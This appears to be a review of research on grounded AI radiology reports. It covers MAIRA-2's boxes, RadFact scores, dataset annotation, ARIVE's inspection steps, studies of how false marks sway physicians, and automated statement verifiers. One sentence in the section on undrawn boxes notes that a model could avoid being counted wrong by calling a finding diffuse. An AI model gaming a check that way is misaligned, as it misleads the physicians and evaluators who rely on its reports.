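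A reader who checks the passages cited in a report can't discover from them what it wrongly left out, such as a threat missing from a list of threats to a species or the main finding missing from a summary. Software may also fail to retrieve everything a reader needs. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten retrieved passages contained all the evidence for a claim 81.5% of the time.

Readers also need the full source when a later sentence might change the meaning of the quotation, as in the note that withdrew the footbridge's safety finding. Opening the document at the highlighted quotation lets them start with the evidence and continue into the surrounding text. In the conservation study, people with the full article took about 13 seconds longer per answer than people with three paragraphs. Those were short news articles, and the difference would be much larger for a long engineering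 report.

Sometimes even the whole document isn't enough to check a claim, because it only repeats what another source found. Kambhamettu and colleagues built a tool that labels excerpts that repeat another source's findings and can often show the relevant part of the cited paper. Without this feature, a reader who wants to know how the original researchers arrived at a figure has to find and read their study too.

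## Marked regions in chest X-ray reports

Radiologists describe what they see on a chest X-ray in a short report, and models can now draft these reports. If a draft mentions a little fluid around the left lung, the reader still has to find the fluid on the image. A grounded report includes a box marking each finding that has a definite location.

Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, presented what they believe was the first model to write the full findings of a chest X-ray as a grounded report. This is a list of sentences, each describing at most one observation and followed by as many boxes as it needs to mark the location on the image. Some sentences need no box because they report an absence, such as "No pneumothorax" (no air between the lung and the chest wall), or a finding with no specific location, such as "Diffuse opacity" (a haziness).

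### Scoring the words and the boxes

RadFact, Bannur and colleagues' scoring method, uses a language model to decide whether each sentence in the draft follows from the radiologist's report. It scores the boxes separately. A sentence's boxes pass if at least half of their area lies inside the boxes a radiologist drew for the matching findings. The table shows MAIRA-2's results on two test sets.

| Measure | What it counts | GR-Bench | PadChest-GR |
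|---|---|---|---|
| Logical precision | Share of all sentences that the radiologist's report supports | Over 70% | 56% |
| Grounding precision | Among supported sentences with boxes, the share with boxes in the right place | 68.8% | 80.2% |
| Spatial precision | Among all sentences with boxes, the share with both the words and the place right | 33.5% | 37.1% |

Suppose a draft has ten sentences with boxes. Five of the sentences are correct, and four of those five have their boxes in the right place. Grounding precision is then 4/5, or 80%, and spatial precision is 4/10, or 40%.

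The words were right in about 49% of sentences with boxes on GR-Bench and about 46% on PadChest-GR, calculated by dividing spatial precision by grounding precision. On GR-Bench, sentences with boxes were therefore less reliable than the draft as a whole, so a reader would be wrong to take a box as a sign of confidence. The difference is probably due to the many routine statements without boxes, such as "No pneumothorax", which are usually true.

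RadFact also measures how much of the radiologist's boxes the model's boxes cover, and comparing this coverage with grounding precision can reveal boxes that are too large. *RadSight* (2026) gives an example, chosen to show its own model's strength, in which two models had to locate the same pneumothorax. One drew a box that contained all of it but covered 32% of the image, about 16 times the area of the correct box. The other's box also contained all of it and had an intersection over union of 0.83 with the correct box. Only the second box would help a physician much in locating the pneumothorax. On GR-Bench, MAIRA-2 scored above 90% for coverage and 69% for grounding precision, which suggests that its boxes were often too large.

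### What the boxes cost to draw

*PadChest-GR* (Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) describes how 14 radiologists at a Spanish hospital created one of these datasets. GPT-4 first split existing reports into sentences with one finding each. Two radiologists then checked every abnormal X-ray and its list of findings, and three senior radiologists settled 989 disagreements. Finally, two radiologists separately drew boxes for each of the 7,037 findings.

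Experts often drew different boxes for the same finding. For the 5,242 findings with a second set of boxes, the median intersection over union between the two sets was 0.53, just above the 0.5 that a common rule requires for a match. To choose the official set, the researchers preferred one that lay mostly inside the other, then one drawn by a senior radiologist, and in 436 cases they chose at random. A model can therefore lose marks for a box that a qualified radiologist would have drawn.

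The radiologists were told not to draw a box for a diffuse finding if the box would cover more than half the image. They left 11.7% of the findings without boxes. For example, 13 X-rays showed osteopenia, a loss of bone density, but the dataset has only one box for it.

This rule is a problem for anyone who wants a model to localize every claim. PadChest-GR also contains 3,422 sentences reporting that something is absent or normal. Together with the findings that have no box, they make up about 41% of its sentences. A model that had to localize them all could leave out true findings, invent locations, or draw uninformative boxes around the whole chest. Requiring either a box or a reason for omitting one would be safer, much as Deng and colleagues let their model call a photograph fake without marking a flaw. Someone would have to check the reasons too, because a model could avoid being counted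 wrong by calling a finding diffuse.

Developers can avoid drawing some of the regions by hand. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026) describes training a model on regions that other models outlined. The regions for medical devices came from a separate detector, which left 24% of device findings without a region.

### Inspecting regions before writing

MAIRA-2's boxes show where a finding is, but not how the model reached it. Huang, Lin and colleagues trained a model called ARIVE to inspect parts of the X-ray before writing its report (*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, 2026). ARIVE requests a crop of a region such as the heart, writes an interpretation, and then either requests another region or writes the report. A reader can trace each finding back to the step where it first appeared.

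A language model produced ARIVE's training data by rewriting 159,416 finished reports as step-by-step inspections and adding boxes from a dataset that outlines 29 anatomical regions. No radiologist wrote these steps, and Huang and colleagues warn against treating them as a record of how radiologists think. The boxes mark anatomy, not disease, so a box around the heart is equally accurate whether or not the heart is enlarged.

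ARIVE's training rewarded accurate boxes and accurate findings separately. When the researchers removed the reward for accurate findings in the final report, the boxes became more accurate but the report became less accurate. The boxes' average intersection over union rose from 0.474 to 0.493, while the report's accuracy score fell from 0.505 to 0.463.

It is also unclear how much inspecting regions improved the reports, because no version combined reinforcement learning with training on reports alone. A version trained only on reports scored 0.335 on GREEN, which weighs correct findings against clinically significant errors. Adding the inspection steps lowered the score to 0.320, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.360.

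ARIVE's steps fully supported 95.8% of 597 claims in its final reports, but a report can be consistent with the steps and still be inaccurate. In one case, ARIVE displayed the heart, described it as mildly enlarged and repeated this in its report, although the radiologist's report didn't mention any enlargement.

To test whether the steps help people find errors, one radiologist reviewed 100 of ARIVE's reports beside the X-rays, first without the steps and then, two weeks later, with them. The radiologist found errors in 8 reports the first time and 11 the second. The median time per report rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds, which adds roughly half an hour per 100 reports. The radiologist may have found more errors because of the steps or simply because it was a second look.

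### How physicians respond to boxes

Bannur and colleagues expected boxes to help physicians verify drafts. They cited *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), a small experiment in which five radiologists judged whether 90 chest X-rays needed a follow-up scan, first alone and then with results from a simulated AI system. Working alone, the radiologists missed 2.7% of the cancers that the system would wrongly label as normal. With the system's results, they missed 33.0% of those cancers if the system never drew boxes and 20.7% if it drew boxes on the X-rays it called abnormal.

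This is weak evidence that boxes help people check findings. The missed cancers had no boxes, because the system had called those X-rays normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images let the radiologists give these more attention. But the comparison uses four X-rays, and the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had seen every image three times.

The Radiological Society of North America's article *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes a larger experiment by Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues. They had 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnose eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was right for six cases and wrong for two. They randomly assigned the physicians to see either a box around the suspicious area or a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

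| Explanation | Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Similar past case | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Boxes helped physicians more when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, physicians got about three quarters of diagnoses wrong with either explanation, and the small difference between the two could easily be chance. No group worked without advice, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these mistakes the advice caused.

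The researchers also measured "simple trust", or how quickly physicians brought their diagnosis into line with the advice or moved away from it. Boxes increased simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong, so physicians saved time by accepting good advice quickly but also accepted bad advice more quickly. Some experiments with highlighted text found the same trade-off.

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) compared readings with and without boxes. Three radiologists each looked for lung nodules in 180 chest X-rays. With a correct box, they were right in 89% of readings, up from 72% without it. With a false box on an X-ray that had no nodule, they were right in 23 of 36 readings, down from 31 without it. One radiologist accounted for five of the eight additional errors, so people may differ greatly in how far they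 follow a false box.

With a correct box, the radiologists first looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and looked at more of the lungs. A box can therefore lead to a more thorough search, though the session with boxes came first, which may also have slowed them down.

### False marks and experience

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested how false marks affect radiologists with different levels of experience. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. They read each scan twice, once with marks from a commercial AI system and once without, at least four weeks apart. The system outlined suspected aneurysms instead of drawing boxes around them. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark.

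| Readers (three in each group) | Aneurysms found, without / with AI | False marks rated "certainly not present", without / with AI | Seconds per scan, without / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a year of neuroradiology | 69% / 100% | 19 / 7 of 30 | 228 / 164 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 97% / 97% | 18 / 14 of 30 | 157 / 126 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 94% / 97% | 19 / 19 of 30 | 154 / 118 |

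The marks had the largest effect, both good and bad, on the least experienced readers. With the marks, these readers found every aneurysm, but they were much less willing to rule one out where the system had made a false mark. They recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the false marks, compared with 9 when they read the same places without AI. The neuroradiologists read the scans about a quarter faster, and the false marks had no measurable effect on these readers.

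Experience may not protect radiologists against every pressure to recommend follow-up. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists wrongly recommended follow-up more often when they believed the AI result would stay in the patient's file (86.0% against 80.5%).

False marks may be especially burdensome in screening, where few patients have the disease. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* reports that three AI products made between 65 and 147 false detections per 1,000 X-rays, compared with 2 for the human first readers.

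### Checking statements against the patient's report

In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) tried to automate some of the checking. Their verifiers receive an AI-written statement, the patient's radiology report and text cited from Radiopaedia, an online reference work. They don't receive the X-ray or any boxes.

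A verifier should accept the statement "the patient's heart is not enlarged" only if the patient's report agrees and the cited text supports it. Earlier tests removed or replaced the citation but left the report unchanged, so a verifier could pass them while ignoring the report. To prevent this, the researchers trained verifiers on pairs of examples with the same statement and citation but different patients' reports, one agreeing with the statement and the other contradicting it.

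Each verifier's threshold was set so that it accepted 90% of the supported examples in the main test set. In reports where a language model had planted errors, the new verifiers accepted an average of 24% of the statements that the patient's report contradicted, while verifiers trained without contradicted examples accepted 83%. When the patient's report agreed with a statement but the citation didn't support it, the new verifiers accepted 17%, while general language models without the verifiers' training accepted 83%.

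The check also rejected statements that agreed with the patient's report. When the cited text came from articles kept out of training, the new verifiers accepted only 18% to 73% of these statements, depending on the verifier. A physician would have to review the rejected statements or lose correct information.

The researchers also tested statements from six models that write reports, including MAIRA-2. By the researchers' labels, the patient's report contradicted 299 of MAIRA-2's 648 statements. The labels treat any finding missing from the report's summary as absent, so some of these statements may describe things that the radiologist saw but left out of the summary. The new verifiers accepted 27% to 58% of the contradicted statements from the six models.

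Two radiologists checked samples of the automatic labels. The labels agreed with each radiologist almost as well as the radiologists agreed with each other on whether a report described a finding as present (a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 and 0.93, against 0.95). The radiologists agreed much less on whether a reference sentence supported a finding (0.57). The labels are therefore more reliable for judging how well a verifier uses the patient's report than how well it uses the citation.

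This method requires an existing report, so it can't check a model's first draft for a new X-ray. It also checks only whether seven findings are present or absent, so it can't detect a misplaced box or an error in a finding's severity.

### What a box leaves unsettled

A box can mark something real that the model has misinterpreted. In the aneurysm scans, all ten false findings were normal features of blood vessels that could look like aneurysms, such as loops and small branches. The radiologists had to decide what each marked structure was.

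A shadow on a chest X-ray can also have several explanations. In one case presented by Huang and colleagues, a general-purpose model attributed a shadow at the base of the left lung mainly to worsening pneumonia. The radiologist reported that the shadow was unchanged and probably due to a long-standing partial collapse of the lung. A box around the shadow would fit either diagnosis. To choose between them, a physician needs earlier images and the patient's history.

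Boxes also can't show a finding that the model left out. When a radiologist reviewed 20 of MAIRA-2's drafts, 15 of the 25 corrections were for omitted findings. A physician who looks only at the marked areas would miss these, so physicians still need to read the rest of the image in full.

Even inaccurate boxes can be useful if readers treat them as places to look. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* describes an AI system that marks possible lesions in video from a swallowed camera. Although 63% of its boxes didn't correspond to a confirmed lesion, physicians using it finished in 13.7 minutes on average instead of 17.9. In a subgroup of 131 cases, they found 98% of the more important lesions instead of 83%.
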